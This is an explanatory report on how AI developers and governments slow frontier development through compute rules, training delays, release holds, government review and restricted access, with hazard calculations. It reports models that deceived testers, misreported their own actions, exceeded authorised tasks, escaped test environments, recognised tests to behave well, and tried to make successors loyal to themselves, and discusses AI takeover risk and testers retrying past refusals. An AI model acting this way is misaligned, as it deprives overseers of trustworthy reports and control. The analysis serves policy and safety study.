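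A rule setting minimum shares of computing power would deal with that difficulty by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the 25 percent they spend on safety research. Another 70 percent would be reserved for customers, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would pay for it and then share the benefits with every competitor. But a company that must publish everything may keep its best code out of the experiments, making the safety research less relevant to real models. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5 percent, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

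Fixed shares add most of their time while models are still relatively weak, and the nine-month lag adds more of its time later. The project recommends choosing one of the two. An auditor would have to decide when a model is helping with AI research, which is harder than counting chips. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research from the lag, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them.

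The project's preferred rule is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger each company's work creates, and the company would have to keep it below a limit. The project's example covers the same 18 months as Gan's scenario, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. In this example, proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The project supposes that with a cap, the US could lower that chance to around 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. For three companies, that would mean an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month each.

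Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk a month reach a combined risk of 40 percent in about 17 months. If the slowdown lengthened the dangerous period from 18 months to 30, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the combined risk at 40 percent. A monthly cap therefore has to account for how long the dangerous period will last. These figures are illustrative, and the project stresses that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment.

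The project prefers the cap partly because it can add time late, when the project thinks time is most valuable. Moving too fast is more dangerous then, and researchers have more capable AI to help with alignment and governance. Under the cap, a company could also advance quickly while it had good evidence of safety, then spend longer with a powerful model. Unlike a fixed share of computing power, the cap would give the company a reason to stop using that model if it caught the model trying to make its successor loyal to itself.

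The project lists several risks of waiting for the best moment to slow down. Governments might change their minds, or might agree that the moment had come only after companies had built something more dangerous. An early slowdown would set a precedent, give officials practice, and keep the most capable models from being built while security is too weak to stop thieves from copying them. The cap relies on judgement, so companies can pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. The team agrees on a moderate trial now and an aggressive slowdown by roughly the time AI automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before then.

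The case for delaying late in development is plausible, but it assumes that researchers can trust the AI that helps them. If the models are misaligned and good at hiding it, extra months of their help are worth much less. Adding security late also can't protect weights that somebody has already stolen.

### Progress that continues during a pause

If a pause covers only part of the work, researchers can still look for better algorithms, run small experiments and collect training data for the next large run, while new chips keep arriving. Suppose a company postpones training by 42 days, and its small experiments meanwhile produce a method that shortens the run by 10 days. The model is then only 32 days late. If the company instead uses the method to improve the model, it still arrives 42 days late but is more capable than originally planned.

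This is one reason annawang would restrict the use of a new model but let training continue. Blocking training would let improved methods accumulate and then be used all at once. If each submission for testing stopped their work, developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions.

The AI Futures Project admits that even its strictest pause has gaps. Companies might generate data before the pause for later use, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Under the 70 percent rule, a company could have a customer produce training data with its models and then buy the data back. The project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data, and would have auditors check. It also argues that a company with no computing power for research can't do frontier training, whatever ideas its staff have during the pause.

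That reply works for a full pause but not for Anthropic's delay, which lets small-scale research continue. Anthropic's staff transfers partly address this, because many of the people it moved would otherwise have been improving the methods. Banning small experiments would go further, but it would also stop much of the work the delay is meant to allow. OpenAI, for example, relied on small training runs to test its safeguards before starting the large one.

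How much the continuing research matters also depends on the purpose of the delay. Amodei wrote in September that he wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up with capabilities. If Anthropic uses six weeks to secure its weights, they remain better protected even if the next model is more capable than planned. Alignment research is more likely to lose value, because methods developed for the original model may not be good enough for a stronger one. Anthropic could find out how much of its delay it lost this way by recording what it expected from the November run and having its outside evaluators compare that with the model it trains in January.

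## Holding back a finished model

Unlike a training delay, holding back a finished model lengthens the evaluation window, provided the testers have access to the model throughout. Much of the added time goes to retesting after repairs. Suppose a full round of tests takes 20 days and fixing the faults it finds takes 15. A 60-day window fits two rounds with a repair between them. If the second round finds another fault, the developer must either miss its release date or release a model it knows to be faulty. Extending the window by 42 days leaves enough time for a second repair and a third round.

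### What continues during a hold

Holding back a finished model does little to slow progress at the frontier, because the developer can still use the model for research on the next one. The delay may even speed up progress slightly, because the computing power that would have served the new model to customers is available for research, unless those customers use an older model just as heavily.

The gap between what the developer has and what everyone else has seen then widens. Developer A from the invented example normally releases a model 60 days after training it. If A keeps improving its models and their time horizon doubles every four months, its best internal model on release day can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the model it is releasing. A 90-day hold raises this to about 2.3 times. Legislators, journalists and most academic researchers form their view of AI from models they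 can use, so they would be judging from a model well behind the best one.

How much preparation time outsiders lose depends on when the developer tells them about the model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. In April, about two months into the hold, the company announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington and helped bring about an executive order on testing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

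If companies had to send a regulator the internal risk assessments that Amodei wants the law to require, officials would learn of a held-back model before its release. The public would still know only what the company or the regulator chose to publish.

A finished model can be stolen during a hold. A hold doesn't necessarily make theft more likely, since the model could also be stolen after release, when running it for customers on thousands of machines may expose the weights more. But a hold extends the period in which a stolen copy is most valuable, because nobody else outside the company can use the model's abilities yet. The filters on the company's commercial service also wouldn't apply to a copy running on someone else's computers. A developer worried mainly about theft does better to delay training, as Anthropic did with its next pretraining run.

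A hold doesn't prevent escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, either. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped internal testing environments that summer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

### How long testers have had

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a version about a twelfth the size immediately, then larger ones in May and August. The full model came out in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

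During those months, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reports that people found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from a version half its size. OpenAI also trained a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Staged release made much of this work possible because researchers could study the smaller versions while OpenAI held back the largest.

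In August, about six months after OpenAI's announcement, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This gave the public access to a model of that size eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and the public knew little about the testing in between. OpenAI says it spent more than six months making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts helped look for dangers, according to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). The group that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, but the group had access only to earlier versions and could not fine-tune them. Some of the public was already using GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built the model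 into its Bing search engine in February and confirmed this only when OpenAI released it.

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI staff and outside groups had only days to test the company's newest models, where they had once had months. Some had less than a week with o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software. OpenAI said testing times had fallen because it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

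Automation can shorten existing tests, but it is less clear that it helps with dangers nobody has written a test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. A tester with a week would probably have missed them, unless they already knew from experience with GPT-4 where to look.

Anthropic has since begun to replace evaluators' short visits with permanent placements. Johnson reports that it has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who already work inside a company can prepare before a model is finished, so setting up takes less of the evaluation window. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators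 with limited access can examine less in the same number of days.

### The holds of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

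The model had improved at persisting when a task became hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The two results may be related, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will complete more tasks but also have more chances to work around a limit that somebody set deliberately.

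These faults also make other tests harder to interpret. If testers can't rely on an agent's report of what it did over several hours of work, they have to reconstruct its actions from logs. That takes longer, so they need a longer evaluation window to reach the same level of confidence.

OpenAI does not intend to release the model in its present form, so no test result will lift this hold. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company will keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning to produce later versions of GPT-6. The delay will therefore last until one of those versions passes testing. More training can change the model's abilities as well as its honesty, so some of the test results will be out of date and testers will have to repeat much of the work.

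Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, safeguard programs that screen requests and answers for signs of hacking, weapons work and other abuse. Amodei disclosed the pause on 30 November, writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". If Anthropic can improve them without retraining the models, earlier tests of what the models can do remain valid, and only the safeguards need testing again.

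Some reports confuse this hold with Anthropic's six-week training delay. Johnson describes the six weeks as a postponement of a finished model's release. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives the same impression, although she explains in the article that Anthropic postponed training. Scripps News distinguishes the two in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

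The standard for the classifiers has to balance the risk of allowing harmful requests against the risk of blocking harmless ones. A classifier that blocks every question about computer security would stop hackers, but also the people trying to keep them out. Testers can measure both errors by sending the classifier harmful and harmless requests and counting its mistakes. An outside evaluator could repeat the count, which makes a hold of this kind easier to check than one that depends on a general judgement of safety, although Anthropic still decides how many mistakes are acceptable.

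Anthropic also restricted one frontier model inside the company, delaying full internal deployment and limiting the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Unlike an ordinary release hold, this reduces both the harm a model can do from inside the company and the help it gives with building a successor. The developer loses sales, as it would with any release hold, and also loses some of the work its staff could have done with the model.

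### Government review under Executive Order 14409

OpenAI and Anthropic held these models back by choice. Amodei writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, encourages but does not require developers to let the US government test some models before release.

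A developer first consults the government about a model, possibly while still building it. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The developer can then work with the government to select those partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

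Prairie Public describes the 30 days as a period before public release, but Mondaq and Morrison Foerster, which both go through the provisions in detail, describe them as a period before release to the trusted partners. Public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

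The 30 days are also a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the government has no authority to approve or block a launch, and the order rules out reading it as a basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can decline to take part, and the order doesn't stop those that do take part from releasing a model even if the testers find something alarming.

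Whether the review delays release depends on how long the developer already planned to wait. Developer A, with its usual 60-day evaluation window, can give the government access for the last 30 days and still release the model on schedule. A developer that planned to release after a week would have to wait up to 23 more days.

An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If A had agreed to the full 90 days, it would have had to postpone its release by 30 days. A period of 14 or 30 days would require no delay. The White House dropped its plan to sign the order in May because of concern that it would interfere with innovation, and Trump said he worried about losing the lead over China.

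Several developers had already agreed to government testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called on Congress to make CAISI testing mandatory for the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI's call was partly self-interested, because a mandatory review would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

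Outsiders will struggle to tell how well the voluntary system works. The threshold for a covered model depends on classified tests, and the White House finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model could fall below it and still misreport its own actions, the fault that helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

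### When extra days add little knowledge

More testing time is most clearly useful for finding rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, testers need about 3 ÷ p runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs therefore requires about 30,000 runs. At 1,000 runs a day, this would take 30 days, so a one-week testing window would probably be too short. Computing power can substitute for time, since testers who can do 5,000 runs a day need only six days.

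This calculation doesn't hold if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. Testers then need ten times as many runs, which would take 300 days at the same rate. If it recognises every test, they will never see the failure, however long the developer holds the model back. Making the tests harder to tell from real use would help more than extending the hold.

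Tests that are too easy cause a different problem, because they include too few long tasks to measure a model's success rate on them precisely. If a model completed four of the five tasks of 16 hours or longer in METR's old set, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from about 28 to 99 percent. Running the same five tasks again would show whether the model had been lucky on each one, but it would reveal little about the thousands of other long tasks people do at work.

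New long tasks are slow and expensive to make. Timing three professionals on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and someone must first design the task and a way to score it. A six-week hold would be enough time to make a few such tasks, but evaluators would do better to write them before the model exists. The longer tasks that METR added in November will be useful for every model it tests, whether or not the developer delays the release.

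The number of evaluators also limits how much testing a hold allows. A single team might need four weeks to test a model properly. If five developers finish models in the same week and each holds its model for four weeks, the team can test only one before release. It could test all five if each developer held its model for 20 weeks. But if five more models arrive during that time, the team falls further behind, and the only lasting remedy is to train more evaluators.

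Testing can also stop while a hold continues, as it did during OpenAI's September halt. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July 2026. If a developer suspends such evaluations for 40 days of a 90-day hold, the evaluators have only 50 days to work with the model.

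## Limiting who has access

While a developer holds back a finished model, people outside the company can prepare only from descriptions of it. Restricted access gives some of them the model itself. Those responsible for important software can then use it to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers have anything similar.

Suppose developer A from the invented example gives its model to a group of defenders on day 30 and releases it to the public on day 150. Rival B still releases a similar model on day 120, so the defenders get the ability 90 days before the public does and 210 days before the open weights appear on day 240. If A had held the model back from everyone, the public would have waited just as long, but the defenders would also have had to wait until B's release.

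### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide spread. Toner notes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists permanently would therefore have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. Toner proposes using the buffer to build defences instead.

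She would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can keep their newest models private, which postpones the date when everyone has the capability, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. If her buffer is counted from a clear forecast, it is the same as the preparation window.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded better at hacking. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control, because nobody has experience with that problem.

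*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort the work that could be done during the buffer. It divides the path from AI to damage into five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Training delays and release holds act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three. For a hospital facing hackers, better policing could discourage an attack, patched software could make it fail, and good backups could let doctors keep treating patients if it succeeds.

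Restricting access to a model slows the spread of its capabilities and helps with adaptation. It helps most with patching, because defenders can use the model directly for that work. A hospital doesn't need access to the model to make backups, so it can start as soon as it believes a warning about the model's capabilities.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The main test of this approach began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

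Anthropic restricted the model because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company expected others to build similar models before long and wanted defenders to find the flaws first. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

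Six weeks later, Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 suspected flaws there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91 percent as real, but only 62 percent as high or critical.

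On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group mostly lacked. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

### When the advantage ended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

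With ten attempts each, a difference of three successes could easily be chance, but other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was still ahead. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that GPT-5.5 was close only to an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. By late April, OpenAI's customers could buy a model that sometimes completed the same network attack, but the partners still had a better one.

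Anthropic's general release took longer. On 2 June the company wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release models of this class to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Amodei dates the end of the hold to June, when Anthropic published its safety report on two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If the earliest partners began in mid-March, they had a little over five weeks before GPT-5.5 and 11 to 15 weeks before the hold ended. The organisations that joined on 2 June had at most four weeks.

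Some advantages remained after general release, because developers can restrict functions as well as whole models. In October, Anthropic began offering security professionals three levels of access to its best models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block other customers' hacking requests. Professionals must apply and show that they qualify.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. In September it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported, and gave ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It planned to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak. This lets the public use the rest of the model before every defender has finished preparing, but defenders lose their lead if users find a way past the refusals.

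Access to a hosted model can also end abruptly. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order denies the model to attackers, but also to defenders who have come to depend on it. By October, Anthropic was offering successors to both models.

### How far open-weight models trail

Whatever protection remains from limiting access to a model ends once open-weight models with similar capabilities are released. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag depends on the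 task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, the strongest open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On simulated network attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and they lack active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly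 shorter.

Restricted access can protect a capability only until someone publishes equivalent weights, because hackers then no longer need anyone's permission to use it. Counting from the April announcement, an open-weight model would be expected to match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. The developer may gain some extra time by giving defenders the model before announcing it.

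The open model may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but was less capable. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Open-weight models may take longer than four to seven months to match Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI warns that the measured lag does not show how soon open-weight models will repeat the jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the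 Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July, was still well below the latest frontier models.

The restriction may have lengthened the lag, because followers could not train their models on Mythos Preview's answers. Delaying the open weights would help a hospital more than delaying Anthropic's model alone. But nobody has measured this effect, and OpenAI's early release of GPT-5.5 gave followers another strong model whose answers they could train on.

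### Repairs fall behind

Giving defenders the model sped up their search for flaws much more than their repairs. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic put the average repair time at two weeks, but if that average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the unpatched flaws. Several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

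The backlog has grown since then. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, recorded that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

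This calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be mistaken. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is in code no attacker can reach, or fix it without telling Anthropic. But the count omits thousands of flaws that outside firms had confirmed and Anthropic had not yet reported. Some of these were duplicates, but Anthropic says that limited capacity delayed many reports. Hospitals also remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

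The industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws takes up much of a four-month buffer. A researcher who finds a flaw normally keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, so that users can install it. If a maintainer publishes the patch just before day 90, the details stay secret until about day 135. Four months is about 122 days, so when open-weight models catch up, users could still be installing the patch for a flaw found on the first day of the buffer.

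Companies repairing their own code did much better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was a weaker model that anyone could buy, but these companies had paid staff who could change the code without reporting the flaws to a volunteer. More money and staff for open-source maintainers might therefore improve security more than a few extra weeks of exclusive access.

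Outsiders have found the figures hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a reason for withholding them, since an attacker could use the description of an unpatched flaw. It instead publishes a hash of each finding, so that others can later check that it did not change the details. But VulnCheck, a security company, examined this record after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, in bulk, so the dates it gave for revealing flaws did not match when they appeared. This makes it harder to tell how quickly the programme leads to repairs.

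### Leaks and unequal access

Giving a model to more defenders also creates more chances for it to leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Meta could not undo the leak because the researchers had been given the model's weights. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and let partners use the model through its own service and those of three cloud companies. Someone who stole a partner's password could use the model only until Anthropic noticed and blocked the account.

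But an attacker with even temporary access could find a serious flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5 percent chance of letting an attacker in during the restricted period. The chance that at least one does so is 22 percent with 50 organisations and 63 percent with 200, roughly the number after the June expansion. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will eventually need the most advanced tools. Restricting access to a group that size would do little to keep attackers out.

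Limiting access to a small group leaves out most of the people who need protection. Large technology companies got the model first, while many water and healthcare suppliers had to wait until June. Organizations outside the group still benefit when a partner repairs software they share. For example, a flaw fixed in Linux helps everyone who installs the update. A hospital gains much less if it runs an old program from a small supplier that was never invited. After the free credits run out, access also costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which a volunteer maintainer may struggle to afford without help.

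Anthropic chose the partners itself, although it discussed the model with the US government and suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Amodei thinks the dangers Mythos Preview revealed justify mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. He would restrict that power to four specific dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Similar protections would make sense for choosing which defenders get early access to the best model, because that access is commercially valuable and a company could favour its own customers.

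### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

People who lose access to an AI model may find a way around the restriction. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria and France, who could still use ChatGPT. It used public activity from 27 March to 11 April on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and mainly measured how often people published new releases of their software.

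A study of more than 8,000 developers found that output in Italy fell by about 50 percent relative to other countries in the first two business days after the country's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Data on Google searches and use of the anonymity network Tor also suggested that Italians were using tools to get around the block. If that explains the recovery, the ban delayed many developers' use of ChatGPT by days, although it officially lasted for weeks.

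Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the loss of output look less certain. It added Spain to the comparison, covered more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of their work as well as the quantity. After the ban, less experienced developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the effect evidently varied with experience, the 50 percent fall is a poor guide to what a similar ban would do elsewhere.

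Both studies cover about two weeks and a single profession, and they measure work posted on one website. The service involved also stayed open to the public in neighbouring countries, so Italian developers could regain access with a VPN. A VPN would not have given anyone access to Project Glasswing, which admitted organisations individually.

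## How much safety a month of delay buys

Another month of delay is worthwhile if the risk it removes exceeds the risk and loss it adds. Safety research during that month can make later AI models less dangerous. Meanwhile, the models already in use can still cause harm, customers wait longer for better products, and people die of diseases that more capable AI might have helped to cure. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so researchers have worked out what different guesses about them imply.

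### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

These calculations describe danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. For Gan, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He divides the hazard into two parts, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

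Suppose a developer's current model adds 0.01 of hazard a month and moving to the next model adds 0.05. If the developer takes three months over the move, the total is 0.08, and if it takes six months, the total is 0.11. A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of catastrophe is 7.7 percent with the three-month move and 10.4 percent with the six-month move. For the delay to break even, safety work in the extra three months would have to remove 0.03 of the 0.05 hazard from the move, or 60 percent. If the current model added only 0.001 a month, removing 6 percent would be enough.

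A training pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because existing models stay in use. Withholding a finished model or restricting access to it lowers state hazard because fewer people run the model, although the developer's own staff may still do so.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan uses this distinction to show that slowing down does harm if safety research achieves nothing, because each step forward stays just as dangerous and the world spends longer with each model. In his scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of a laboratory's computing power delays the final model by a year. If safety research is useless, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while requiring the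 laboratory to use 21-month-old models for its research raises it by 16.8 points. The second increase is larger because most of the added delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

This result depends on how speed affects the risk of each advance. If a hurried advance is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, slowing down removes some risk even if nobody learns anything. The result also leaves open what happens afterwards. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner as suggesting that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then raise the risk in the near term but improve the odds of long-run survival, provided the danger falls once the period is over.

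### Gan's model of safety knowledge

Gan adds safety research to this accounting. In his model,

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard at that capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, including methods for aligning, testing and interpreting models. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so a month of research protects against every later model as well as the current one.

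Now suppose the laboratory pauses and afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. A short pause lowers the total risk if

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model.

Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project's 18-month example: a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and a 40 percent chance under a cap on risk. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with the laboratory's computing power held constant, would also lower the chance to 40 percent, although the project's figure did not describe a pause. He calculates that, for this to hold, each month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan therefore assumes the fall from 75 to 40 percent rather than deriving it from his model.

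A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. Twelve months of research add 1.033 to S, which multiplies later hazard by e^(−1.033), or 0.356, reducing it to 0.493. The model in use during the pause adds a hazard of 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other pauses taken at the start.

| Pause | Later hazard | Hazard while waiting | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
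|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 75.0% |
| 1 month | 1.272 | 0.002 | 1.274 | 72.0% |
| 6 months | 0.827 | 0.011 | 0.838 | 56.7% |
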